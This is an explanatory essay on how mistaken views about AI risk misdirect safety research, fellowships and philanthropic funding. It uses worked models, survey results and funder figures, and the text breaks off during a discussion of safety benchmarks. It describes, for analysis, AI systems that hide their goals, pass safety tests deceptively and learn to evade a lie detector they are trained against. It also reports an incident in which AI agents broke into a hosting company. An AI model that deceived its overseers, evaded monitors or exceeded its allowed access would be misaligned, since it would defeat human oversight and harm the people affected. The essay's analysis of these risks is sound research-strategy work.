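# How mistaken strategic views about AI risk misdirect research and make well-meant actions backfire

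## What a strategic view is and how it can be mistaken

AI safety is the field in which researchers, funders and officials try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from systems more capable than today's. It grew out of online discussions in the 2000s about machines that might match or exceed human intelligence. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now have safety research teams. Much of the field's work is on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

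A strategic view is a set of beliefs about what the danger from AI is, when and how it would arise, and which actions would reduce it. Anyone who works on the problem has one, if only implicitly. Aviation engineers can study past crashes, but people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe have no such record, so they act on a forecast. If their view is wrong, their work may fail to reduce the danger or may increase it.

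Researchers act on such views when they choose a problem, an employer and what to publish. Grantmakers, who distribute money from foundations and private donors, decide which lines of work can hire people. Policymakers decide what the law requires of developers and which risks get official attention. How much harm an error does depends partly on who makes it. A researcher may lose a few years, a grantmaker can shift a whole field toward the wrong work, and a policymaker can impose rules on people who never shared the view.

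### The terms, in one example

Suppose a foundation pays a team to build a lie detector for chatbots. The program reads a chatbot's internal activity and flags any answer that the chatbot internally represents as false.

The grant is based on a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a particular harm from AI would come about. In this one, a company trains a system more capable than any before it, and during training the system acquires a goal that the company did not intend. The system gives reassuring answers in safety tests, the company releases it, and it then uses its access to money and computers to pursue that goal against people's wishes. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a talk he gave while at DeepMind, Shah divides a threat model into a development model (how people come to build powerful AI) and a risk model (how that AI leads to catastrophe). He wants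 both to concern the same kind of system. If the next generation of systems works in a way that the lie detector cannot read, for example, the detector will be useless on them even if the risk model is right about deception. Shah thought the field did not yet have compelling examples of either kind of model.

The foundation also has a theory of change, the chain of causes by which it expects the work to reduce harm. The team builds the detector, the company runs it before release, the alarm goes off, and the company holds the system back. Some of these steps are on the critical path, meaning that people must complete them to prevent the harm. Other work, even if it is good, does not change the outcome. The company's managers might release the system regardless of the alarm because a rival is about to release its own. In that case, raising the detector's accuracy from 90% to 99% would not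 prevent the harm, since the missing step is the managers' willingness to act.

In that situation the grant is a misallocation, meaning effort that, on the available evidence, reduces risk less than the best use of the same resources would. A misallocated grant can still do some good. The amount depends on its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If the company's engineers would have built the same detector six months later without the grant, its impact is that the detector exists six months earlier.

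A backfire is worse, because an action meant to reduce a risk increases it. For example, the detector raises no alarm, so managers give the system access to servers that they would otherwise have kept closed. Or engineers retrain the system until the alarm stops, and the system learns to evade the detector.

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson place strategy between values (what to aim for) and tactics (how to carry out a given plan). They argue that people who skip the middle level still follow an implicit strategy, such as the rule that when something seems important, one should try to persuade influential people of it. In young fields such rules are often wrong, because few people have thought them through and no feedback has corrected them. The three had a stake in this conclusion because they were also making the case for Convergence, a new organisation for strategy research, but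 the mechanism is plausible enough on its own.

### Rival views of the danger

Whether the lie detector is on the critical path depends on what the danger is, and people in and around the field have at least five different views about that.

The first is takeover by misaligned AI, in which systems with goals that nobody intended become capable enough to seize control. *Strategic implications of AI scenarios*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how to reduce future suffering, describes beliefs that favour technical work on this problem. One is that loss of control is the default outcome, or at least fairly likely. Another is that AI will pass quickly from human level to far beyond it. A third is that this could happen soon, before many others have started work. Someone who believes all this may think the lie detector is well worth its downsides. They may also think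 campaigns to spread better human values would be wasted, since those values would matter much less once people had lost control.

People who fear misuse most focus on the person giving the orders, such as a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen or a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network. They put their effort into security, limits on access and monitoring. A lie detector would not flag a chatbot that truthfully explains how to grow a dangerous virus. On this view, work that only makes systems more faithful to their users is wasted, or even harmful, as long as anyone can be the user.

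Humans could also lose control gradually, by handing over one decision after another to AI systems until they no longer steer the whole, even though each system may do as its owner asks. In *AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche*, Borretti (2026) attacks the common picture of a good future in which researchers solve alignment and a superintelligent system then runs the world for everyone's benefit. He considers that disempowerment too. CLR's post gives a structural reason why the usual remedies might fail. If advanced AI resembles an economy more than a single agent, there is no unified agent to control, and steering its technical development could be as hard as steering industrialisation was. Making each system honest would then be wasted effort if it had no effect on the handover, and a good lie detector might even speed the handover up. Both texts are arguments by individual writers,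 and neither measures how far such a process has gone.

*Wei Dai's Shortform* lists further dangers that do not require a takeover: concentration of power, manipulation by persuasive AI, and the mistreatment of AI systems that may have experiences. Dai thinks at least one of them probably has no acceptable solution without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. If so, a movement that tries to solve these problems without a pause may only make its members more overconfident.

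A fourth group regards AI as an ordinary technology that spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues for this view. On this view, preparing for a sudden takeover is wasted effort. The lie detector might still be useful as a check that a hospital runs before it buys a product.

Finally, some give priority to present harms such as discrimination, the mistreatment of workers and environmental damage. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, from 2025, urges policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on risks more urgent than existential ones, meaning threats to humanity's survival. On that advice, the foundation should have paid for an audit of hiring software. But Brookings also grants that measures to protect human safety will become necessary as AI approaches human intelligence. Its disagreement with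 the takeover camp is therefore partly about timing, and someone who expected AI to reach that point ten years sooner could accept the rest of the reasoning and reverse the conclusion.

### Three standards of error

Each camp can call the others' work wasted, so the word "mistaken" needs a standard.

Events refute a view when it implied something observable and the opposite happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, expected a very rapid rise from human-level AI to superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2018 for a much slower one. Richard Ngo worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, and his history of the field, *What just happened?* (2026), judges that events have vindicated Christiano. This verdict is partial because nobody has yet seen the last part of the rise to superintelligence. Ngo notes that several researchers, including Christiano,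 now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without waiting for more chips.

A plan can fail even if it is based on a correct forecast. Christiano foresaw that developers might approach human-level AI without any fundamentally new insight into intelligence. Ngo accepts this prediction but thinks the research strategy built on it failed.

A view can also be poorly supported, meaning that people held it more confidently than the evidence warranted at the time, though it may still turn out to be true. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes this criticism of numerical forecasts of human extinction from AI. A forecaster normally begins with a reference class, a set of similar past events whose frequency gives a first estimate. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution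 and accidents with mass deaths. None of these shows how likely developers are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The objection applies strongly to a funder who splits a budget based on a 12% estimate and would have split it differently at 3%. It gives much less support to someone who concludes that the danger is small, because no reference class supports that estimate either. An unsupported view can last a long time in this field because, as *Good research takes are not sufficient for good strategic takes* points out, the person who holds it may never get enough evidence to change their mind.

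The weakest standard is dispute, where competent people look at much the same evidence and disagree. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, for example, McLean (2024) found more opposition than expected to the standard takeover view across 17 interviews with AI safety experts. Most of the disagreement among the five views is of this kind. We can properly draw only conditional conclusions from a disputed view, such as "if misuse is the main danger, the lie detector is a misallocation", because dropping the "if" would mean taking a side.

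### Bad luck, bad decisions and unknown signs

A sound decision can turn out badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe from the company's next system is 10% without the detector. With it, the chance falls to 5% if the managers use it carefully and rises to 15% if it makes them complacent. The foundation investigates and estimates a 20% chance of complacency. The expected risk with the detector is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%, so the grant is a sensible bet. If the managers do become complacent, the foundation has been unlucky. If it had made the grant without asking about complacency, the decision would have been careless even if everything went well.

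This distinction matters for the most serious charge in Ngo's history, which is that the alignment community set out to advance alignment faster than AI capabilities and mostly achieved the reverse. He calls the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization". One commenter on *What just happened?* replied that capabilities were much easier to advance, especially while systems were weak. If no feasible course would have given a significantly better ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress, it is not clear that anyone made a mistake. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on there having been no such course, and the unfavourable ratio alone cannot show that.

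Ngo will not claim with confidence that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because that would take large-scale reasoning about consequences, which he admits he cannot do reliably. This is sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether an action helps or harms on balance. In the foundation's case, the sign depends on the probability of complacency, *p*. The expected risk with the detector is 5% + 10% × *p*, which equals the original 10% when *p* is 50%. If the foundation can only place *p* somewhere between 20% and 70%, it does not know whether its grant would lower or raise the risk, and a larger grant would not resolve this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general point in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Rozendal and colleagues quote: "For many key parameters, we are radically uncertain even about their sign".

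In a forum exchange around the end of 2025, Ngo discussed whether research can remove this uncertainty. He complained that many people pay lip service to the ideas that the AI safety movement significantly accelerated AI capabilities and that work on AI governance polarised the US administration against safety, but almost nobody was trying to work out how to avoid further mistakes of that kind. Elsewhere, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he explains the polarisation by saying that AI governance sided with the Democrats in a way that alienated Donald Trump's MAGA movement. He asserts this without showing how policy would otherwise have gone.

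Ngo thought the field's concepts were too weak, so conclusions about what is good or bad can flip when someone notices a consideration that everyone had missed. Conclusions in physics flip less often. Relativity changed what space and time mean but left most practical results of Newton's mechanics intact. Ngo wants theories of comparable depth before people rely on long chains of strategic reasoning. He doubts, for instance, that "human power grab" is a clear category, because he expects it to be ambiguous how much of the responsibility lies with people and how much with AI systems. His interlocutor found power grabs purely by humans and purely by AI both plausible, and thought the distinction useful because some safeguards against misaligned AI do nothing about ambitious humans.

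The interlocutor attributed sign uncertainty more to politics than to poor concepts. He suggested that social and political processes are chaotic, and that removing the uncertainty might require something like the ability to run many simulations of whole societies. Ngo answered that planetary motion also seemed arbitrary until Kepler found its laws, and that the easiest way to build a simulation is to have a good theory first. The interlocutor replied that some things really are chaotic, but granted that it is unclear how much of the unpredictability is inherent.

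If better theory can show whether an action will help or harm, a careful funder should pay for theory and wait. If it can't, the funder does better with steps that do little damage when they go wrong. Kepler's example is a doubtful guide here, because politicians and rival companies react to safety campaigns, whereas planets do not react to astronomers. But some of these reactions can be foreseen without deep theory. The commenter who defended the alignment community also held that drawing attention to the importance of human-level AI will inevitably lead some people to race towards it. A funder who believed that could have weighed that risk before paying for the publicity.

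## How people come to act on views they have not examined

People need to ask what a plan assumes to weigh its risks before acting, but the usual route into AI safety leaves them little time for this.

*How I failed to form views on AI safety* is one newcomer's account of an early step towards acting on unexamined views. The writer encountered AI risk through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and at first found it weird. After reading two of the standard books and taking an introductory course, they still had no model of why other people thought AI safety was important, so they found it hard to say what they really thought or to change their mind. They were also afraid of concluding that the risk did not matter, and put off deciding.

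The next stage is often a fellowship, in which a junior researcher spends 8 to 12 weeks on a project, usually under an experienced mentor. One such programme, MATS, trains more than 100 aspiring researchers a year. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) credits these programmes with producing some of the top technical talent in AI safety. Berger runs the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which pays for several of the programmes.

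### Where the examination drops out

In a 2026 forum post, someone who had talked one-to-one with about 75 fellows from the ERA, IAPS, GovAI, LASR and Pivotal programmes described the path fellows usually take. They absorb the general mood, pick a project, carry it out and write a paper, without working out for themselves why AI is dangerous. The post's standard for having done so is being able to rebuild the argument without appealing to an authority.

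Suppose a fellow joins an elite ten-week programme on the dangers of superintelligence, under a mentor who builds lie detectors for chatbots. She begins to wonder whether a company's managers would act if a detector raised an alarm. Looking into this properly might take three weeks, and she might conclude that she should be working on something else. But the mentor took her on to work on detectors. She also needs a job afterwards, and an employer can judge a paper on detector accuracy much more easily than a better understanding of when alignment is hard. And if she doesn't know why superintelligence is dangerous, admitting it in such a programme is embarrassing. The most confused fellows are therefore the least likely to speak up, so to each of them, everyone else seems to understand.

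One reader of the post suggested that such a fellow should say she doesn't know *whether* superintelligence threatens humanity, since by saying "why" she assumes that it does.

The post's author thinks a large fraction of fellows could not explain a threat model in detail, predict what a leading researcher would say about a new question, or write down their own view and find its gaps. The post is decent evidence that this pattern exists but poor evidence of how common it is, because the estimate comes from the author's memory of career chats, research feedback and casual conversations, without a standard set of questions or a count. Most of the fellows worked on governance, and the author is less confident that the claim holds for technical researchers. The author also admits to fitting the description and says they may be projecting it onto others.

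There are exceptions. The author notes that a fair number of mentors let fellows do roughly what they like, and at least one fellow made the field's premises his subject. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts during the ERA fellowship about why they disagree.

The post's author also raises the good objection that people may come to understand the problem by doing research, running experiments and hitting dead ends alongside a good mentor. The author partly agrees, and thinks a programme that pushes for output is probably better than one that produces 30 deeply confused people and no papers.

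How well this works depends on which premise is in doubt. A fellow who spends ten weeks on a lie detector will learn a lot about whether a program can read a chatbot's internal activity, because her experiments will fail if it cannot. But she will learn nothing about whether managers would hold back a release, because none of her experiments test that. This gap matters less in a mature science than in AI safety, where the basic questions are still open. According to the post, a chemist can do useful work without a theory of why chemistry matters, because chemists broadly agree on what is known and what to try next.

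The fellow could also leave the question to her mentor, who has had years to think about it. That is a sensible way to divide the work if the mentor has done the thinking, but the mentor may have left it to the funder. In closing advice for another fellowship, a researcher told its members not to trust employers, mentors, colleagues or funders to keep track of the whole path to a solution for them.

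People can also state a threat model without having fully examined it. Another reader of the post replied that the matter was simple. If people build something that is smarter than any human, pursues goals, learns from experience and is cheap to copy, they will lose control of it and at best end up as its pets. Other readers disputed the assumption that nobody can control anything much smarter than themselves. One imagined a superintelligence designed to answer a single mathematical question, print the answer and switch itself off. The reader who had proposed the model then added that an AI need not be much smarter than people. One with the ability of an average Nobel laureate, working for a dollar an hour and copied freely, would still outcompete them. This argument depends more on cost and numbers than on intelligence, and it points to different safeguards. The original model contained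 both arguments, but the difference between them became clear only after other readers objected.

### Relying on other people's views

Deference means holding a view because others hold it, without being able to reconstruct the reasons for it. This is often sensible, as when patients defer to doctors, who usually find out soon whether a treatment worked. Experts on AI catastrophe get no such feedback, so there is less reason to assume the most respected among them are right.

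Hidden deference also makes evidence look stronger than it is. If ten colleagues all expect human-level AI around 2040, a newcomer may count ten independent forecasts, even when nine of the colleagues took the date from the tenth.

People from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, were also among the field's main sources for forecasts of when AI would arrive. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where much of the field's discussion takes place, said whose forecasts they relied on most, second-most and third-most. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, was in the next group, along with Christiano, Yudkowsky and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

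The respondents were volunteers, and they had to decide for themselves how much thought they must give a borrowed view before calling it their own. Some may have said their views were independent because it sounds better. One person who commented on the results admitted that even their supposedly independent views owed a great deal to the dates Cotra and Kokotajlo had given, and that they would have given those forecasts less weight if they had been seeing them for the first time.

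*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* asks people to name their sources and offers sample sentences. In one, the speaker admits to relying on Cotra only because she seems to have thought about the question more than anyone else. A reader hoped a survey would reveal "deference cycles", in which people rely on one another.

### What 17 experts thought had gone wrong

Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean interviewed 17 senior experts for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. He used a standard list of questions: what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, what would prevent one, and what mistakes the AI safety community had made. He asked the experts to answer from their own picture of the world rather than defer to others.

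Seven people expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, with some additions, while four expected something quite different. Seven accepted to some degree the story of takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. Four thought that progress would probably become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely.

The 17 interviewees did not agree on what mistakes the field had made. Nine complained that it relied too heavily on long theoretical arguments, and eight that it was too insular. Six thought it communicated badly with the public. Five thought the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. Four said people in the field did not think enough for themselves. Three said it had neglected policy and public opinion for too long. Three said calling for a pause in AI development was an error, though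 one other interviewee favoured a pause.

These numbers are minimums, because McLean did not raise every subject with everyone. Four people raised a lack of independent thought as a problem, but the other 13 did not necessarily disagree. His questions also changed as he went along. He chose people partly for their seniority and the variety of their opinions, and partly because he could reach them. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

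Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, took part. McLean approached some of its staff, but none were available. Their absence matters most for the complaint about theory, because Yudkowsky's arguments were one of its main targets and several interviewees criticised MIRI itself. The nine critics went largely unanswered, although one interviewee, Evan Hubinger, defended MIRI's earlier work.

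Several of the complaints help explain why people don't examine their premises. Some interviewees called the field insular because it shares much of its research on its own forums, where the work gets less peer review than in academic journals. Others said it was insular because researchers with a background in computer science or mathematics ignore what social scientists know about norms and values. In both cases, the people most likely to question a shared assumption never see it. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, suspected that the insularity was partly deliberate, because members preferred to work with people who shared their views. She also accused technical researchers of persuading themselves that the work they happened to enjoy was the best way to save the world.

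Alex Turner spoke of "hero worship" towards a few leading thinkers, and Daniel Filan thought newcomers were too quick to ask for the community-approved way of doing things. One interviewee, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people defer without realising it. If he is right, people who are asked for their own view, including McLean's interviewees, may unknowingly give someone else's. Jamie Bernardi noted that the field had become a major voice in AI policy, so an error by a handful of thinkers could now affect people far outside it.

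A handful of interviewees objected to McLean's whole project because they thought people in AI safety already spend too much time on theories of change. This need not contradict the complaint about deference, since people can discuss such theories at length and still get all of them from the same few writers.

### Have priorities changed since?

McLean's interviews date from when GPT-4 was the usual example of an advanced model. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, rated what the field should do more or less of, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Work against takeovers by humans using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average, at +0.78. Work against takeover by misaligned AI, the most common catastrophe story in McLean's interviews, scored −0.14. Most of that slight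 preference for less came from respondents who expected advanced AI after 2032.

When the organisers asked which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, only 15% of respondents included technical safety research among their three choices. It ranked tenth out of 14, while advocacy and policy were near the top. However, someone who thinks technical research is essential could still have left it out because they think it already has enough resources.

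A critic of the results argued that the survey's procedure had produced some of the agreement. The organisers had invited people partly because they held similar views, given them memos by prominent figures who recommended more work on human takeovers, and then asked for their priorities. He guessed that those invited represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that long-standing disagreements were part of the reason for running the survey.

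The organiser's defence is plausible, but the averages would look the same whether respondents had reconsidered the threat or picked up a newly respectable opinion. To find out which happened, someone would have to ask respondents for their reasons. The comparison with McLean's group, which was much smaller and chosen differently, can't replace that.

### How one funder multiplies a view

An unexamined view does more damage when it guides a large share of the money. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 guide for people who seek or give grants, estimates what the main funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. These are its figures for five of the largest:

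| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Coefficient accounts for nearly three-quarters of the 2025 giving in the bulletin. The figure is rough because many entries are best guesses, some money appears twice, and Coefficient's entry leaves out grants it did not make public.

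The 2026 forecast for Coefficient looks too high. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Berger expects Coefficient to give away $2 billion this year, about half of it to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. The other half must cover every remaining cause, including farm animals and pandemics. If AI safety received $500 million and the other forecasts held, Coefficient's share would fall to about 40%.

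Suppose a grant officer decides that lie detectors are the most promising line of work. The officer pays for fellowship places, mentors who work on detectors fill them, and some of the fellows later become mentors themselves. A few years later, the next officer sees a lively field with many publications, which looks like independent confirmation of the first officer's judgement. According to the bulletin, Coefficient usually finds grants through its own research rather than through applications, so its starting view matters more.

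Berger reports that Coefficient's technical team spent roughly $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do. The US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic already use some of them to measure whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with creating pandemics. The tests may well be a good use of money. But if the team had misjudged which capabilities matter, the governments and companies that use the tests would have adopted the same mistake.

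Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, compares the funder Coefficient Giving to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. He considers funding too concentrated if no other funder could take over when the main one withdrew, and for many organisations none could. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of an idea, so the funder's view shaped the plan before anyone had applied for a grant.

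Having more independent funders makes valuable research less likely to go unfunded, but it also makes harmful projects more likely to get funded. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of wrongly dismissing a valuable line of research. If one funder holds all the money, there is a 20% chance that the research gets nothing. If three funders judge independently, the chance that all of them dismiss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But a harmful project also needs only one supporter. If each funder has a 20% chance of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one of the three funds it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 49%. Philosophers call this second effect the unilateralist's curse.

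Lewars takes the curse seriously and proposes a handful of large funders who compare notes. This would help them avoid funding harmful projects, but they would no longer judge independently, which would remove some of the protection against shared blind spots. He concedes that new foundations might add little variety if they hired from the same pool. He also declares a conflict of interest, because he advises donors and manages a small fund of his own.

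Berger argues in his defence that it is increasingly wrong to see his organisation as a single funder making decisions from the top. At first, almost all its money came from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who made their fortune from Facebook. Tuna told Stanford PACS, Stanford University's centre for research on philanthropy, that the organisation directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025. That was roughly a fifth of the total, which Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, puts at more than $1 billion across all causes. New donors make the organisation less dependent on one fortune, but if they come for its advice, they diversify its funding more than its judgement.

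Coefficient's published accounts of its own record give limited help in finding errors in its AI strategy. In his 2025 report, Berger quotes Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, and calls this early view and the investments that went with it "very prescient". Karnofsky did take the subject seriously when few other philanthropists did, but he could have been right about the technology and wrong about which grants would make it safer, so the grants need a separate assessment. Tuna has described a regret about lead poisoning, telling Stanford PACS that lead harms children's brains irreversibly and that "those are years we can’t get back".

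Views inside a funder can change. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Berger was a bit sceptical of the focus on AI when he joined. He now thinks the early bets have aged well.

The next large donors may be people who own shares in AI companies. Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. TNW points out that the budget for independent scrutiny of these companies would then rise and fall with their share prices. These donors would make the field less dependent on Coefficient, but many of them would have a financial reason to favour the same strategic views. Someone whose fortune is in Anthropic shares might give generously to research on honest chatbots but hesitate to fund a campaign to stop training them. This is only a suspicion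 about incentives for now, because most of the money has yet to arrive.

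## How a wrong belief misdirects effort: a worked model

A small model gives a sense of how much it costs when a funder is wrong about the danger.

Suppose the main danger from AI comes either from systems that hide their goals (world A) or from people who misuse obedient systems (world B). Research on lie detectors for chatbots (X) reduces the danger only in world A, while research on security and limits on access (Y) reduces it only in world B. A funder that doesn't know which world it is in gives world A a probability *q*, and spends a share *x* of its budget on X and the rest on Y.

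The model assumes diminishing returns, because the first teams on a problem pick the easiest results. A square root expresses this simply: a quarter of the budget achieves half of what the whole budget would. The expected value of a split is then

*V* = *q*√*x* + (1 − *q*)√(1 − *x*)

The best split is the one at which the last dollar spent on X adds as much as the last dollar spent on Y, which means *q*/(2√*x*) = (1 − *q*)/(2√(1 − *x*)). Solving for *x* gives

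*x* = *q*² / (*q*² + (1 − *q*)²)

With even odds, the funder should divide the money equally. A funder who believes *q* = 0.9 should put 0.81/0.82, or about 99%, into X.

Now suppose this funder is overconfident and the evidence supports only 0.5. The 99% split achieves 0.994 in world A and 0.110 in world B, so its expected value is 0.5 × 0.994 + 0.5 × 0.110 = 0.552. An equal split would have given 0.707, so the mistake costs about 22%. If the evidence supports 0.1, the funder gets 0.199 when the best split would have given 0.906, a loss of about 78%. The same calculation for other beliefs gives these losses:

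| Funder's belief in world A | Share spent on X | Loss if evidence supports 0.9 | Loss if it supports 0.5 | Loss if it supports 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 22% | 0% | 22% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 4% | 7% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 0% | 22% | 78% |
| 0.99 | 99.99% | 0.5% | 29% | 88% |

Being too uncertain also wastes effort. A funder who splits the money equally when good evidence supports a probability of 0.9 loses 22%, as much as one who makes the opposite mistake. But an equal split can never lose more than 29%, even if one of the worlds is certain. The confident funder can lose almost everything, because the last dollars taken from Y were doing the most good there. Moving from an equal split to 99% on X gains 0.29 if world A is real and loses about 0.6 if world B is. The move raises the expected value only if world A has a probability above about 68%.

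If returns do not diminish, each dollar on X is worth *q* and each dollar on Y is worth 1 − *q*, so the funder should put everything into the line for the likelier world rather than hedge. A funder who believes *q* is 0.9 when the evidence supports 0.51 loses nothing, because both figures lead to the same choice. If the evidence supports 0.1, the same belief loses 89% of the achievable expected value. Splitting the money equally when the evidence supports 0.9 loses 44%. Splitting is worse still if a project needs a large team before it produces anything, since the funder may end up with two teams that are both too small.

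Estimates of how fast returns diminish in AI safety are mostly guesswork. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* thought that 500 alignment researchers would be much more than half as likely to avert disaster as 1,000. If the chance grew with the square root of the number of researchers, 500 would be about 71% as likely. Another reader found the point nitpicky, partly because the field did not have 500 researchers at the time.

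Few people control a whole field's budget, so most have to consider what others are already doing. Suppose 99% of the field's effort goes to X, and a new researcher gives world A a 70% chance. A little extra work on X is worth 0.7/(2√0.99), or 0.35 per unit of effort, and a little extra work on Y is worth 0.3/(2√0.01), or 1.5. She should work on Y, even though she thinks world A is more likely. CLR reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic, suggesting that effective altruists, as a movement, might do best to pursue a variety of approaches. That requires people to look for neglected approaches, because someone who borrows the field's beliefs and also copies its choice of projects makes the imbalance worse.

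### When the wrong choice does harm

Money spent on the wrong line achieves nothing in the two-world model, but some actions do damage when the belief behind them is false. Let B be the benefit if the belief is true (B no longer refers to a world) and H the harm if it is false. If the belief is true with probability *p*, the expected gain is *p*B − (1 − *p*)H. Acting beats doing nothing only when

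*p* > H / (B + H)

Suppose the foundation from the earlier example has its lie detector and wants to publish the code. The numbers are again invented. Without the code, the chance of catastrophe from the next generation of systems is 10%. If companies use the code only to check finished systems, the chance falls to 8%. If they train their systems against it, the systems learn to evade it and the chance rises to 16%. The benefit is 2 percentage points and the harm is 6, so the foundation should publish only if it is more than 6/(2+6), or 75%, sure that companies will use the code only for checking.

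The foundation is 80% sure and publishes, expecting to lower the risk by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.4 points. If the evidence supports only 60% confidence, publishing raises the expected risk by 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, to 11.2%. In the two-world model, an error of the same size (believing 0.7 instead of 0.5) wasted 7% of the value, whereas here it leads the foundation to do more harm than good in expectation.

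The formula compares only publishing and doing nothing, but the foundation may have better options. It could give the code to one company under a contract that forbids training against it, or first pay someone to find out how companies treat such tools.

### When someone else would have done the work

A funder can be right about the danger and still achieve little if others would have done the same work. A forum post from September 2026 applies this to AI companies, which have commercial reasons to make their products safe because accidents damage their brands and can bring lawsuits or regulation. In the post's model, a company therefore spends on safety until another dollar there earns no more than another dollar spent on making its systems more capable.

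Suppose this point lies at $100 million for a company that wants to stop its chatbot from taking harmful actions. A foundation then pays outside researchers $10 million to do the same kind of work and publish it. The company can now get the same protection for $90 million, so total spending stays at $100 million and the company has $10 million more for other things. The grant's counterfactual impact is roughly zero. It may even be slightly negative, because the company will probably use most of the savings to race faster, although the post's author considers this harm minor while safety budgets are so small. The same argument applies to someone who takes a safety job that the company would have filled anyway.

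The author gives several exceptions. Work that helps prevent an existential catastrophe but does little for a company's profits is much less exposed to the problem. Some companies may also spend more on such work than their commercial interests require. People who care about the outcome may do the work better than people trying to improve a visible score, who might train away the signs of a problem and leave a system that deceives its makers. Someone who trusts a particular company to use money well could also count its savings as a benefit.

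The author also does not think this mistake has wasted much money so far, because companies had little commercial reason to do work relevant to existential risk until recently. The author believes that changed after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The author now recommends funding policy advocacy and ways to verify treaties, partly for a separate reason involving how governments respond to visible accidents. Technology companies may also respond to advocacy by lobbying more, but the author expects this to cancel only part of the effect, because the public distrusts these companies.

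The model is plausible, but the post contains no data on how companies adjust their budgets. The assumption that they cut a dollar for every dollar spent by outsiders is the extreme case. Outside work can also lead a company to spend more, for example by producing a detector cheap and reliable enough to justify hiring a team to run it.

To add partial displacement to the two-world model, suppose companies cut their own spending on X by 80 cents for each outside dollar and do not react to spending on Y. An outside dollar on X then adds only 20 cents' worth of work, and the best share for X becomes 0.2*q*² / (0.2*q*² + (1 − *q*)²). With even odds, that share drops from 50% to about 17%. A funder who believes *q* = 0.9 would still put 94% into X, so an overconfident funder can learn about displacement and barely change the allocation. Both figures would be lower if the calculation included the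 work on X that companies still pay for.

A strategic view includes an estimate of how much others will do. CLR expected that if AI developed slowly, safety might attract about as many resources as climate change does, because customers or regulators would force the industry to prevent damaging failures. It made exceptions for questions that would stay neglected and for the possibility that ordinary safety methods stop working once systems become capable enough. Someone who expects a sudden takeover by misaligned AI can accept the whole displacement argument and still worry that ordinary methods will stop working, since the argument already allows for that.

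Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that AI companies increasingly do the work of making models safe and secure themselves, work that universities might once have done. This makes displacement a more pressing question, but it does not show that commercial interest drives the work.

### Safety scores that rise by themselves

Companies may also improve some safety properties by making their systems more capable. Extra effort on those properties would then change little in the long run. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to identify these properties by examining benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to score and compare models.

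They first took the scores of 26 chatbots on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They combined each chatbot's scores into a single capability score, a weighted average that gives more weight to benchmarks that better separate strong chatbots from weak ones. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the original scores. Then they compared the chatbots' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, −100% that one is the reverse of the other, and 0% that they are unrelated.

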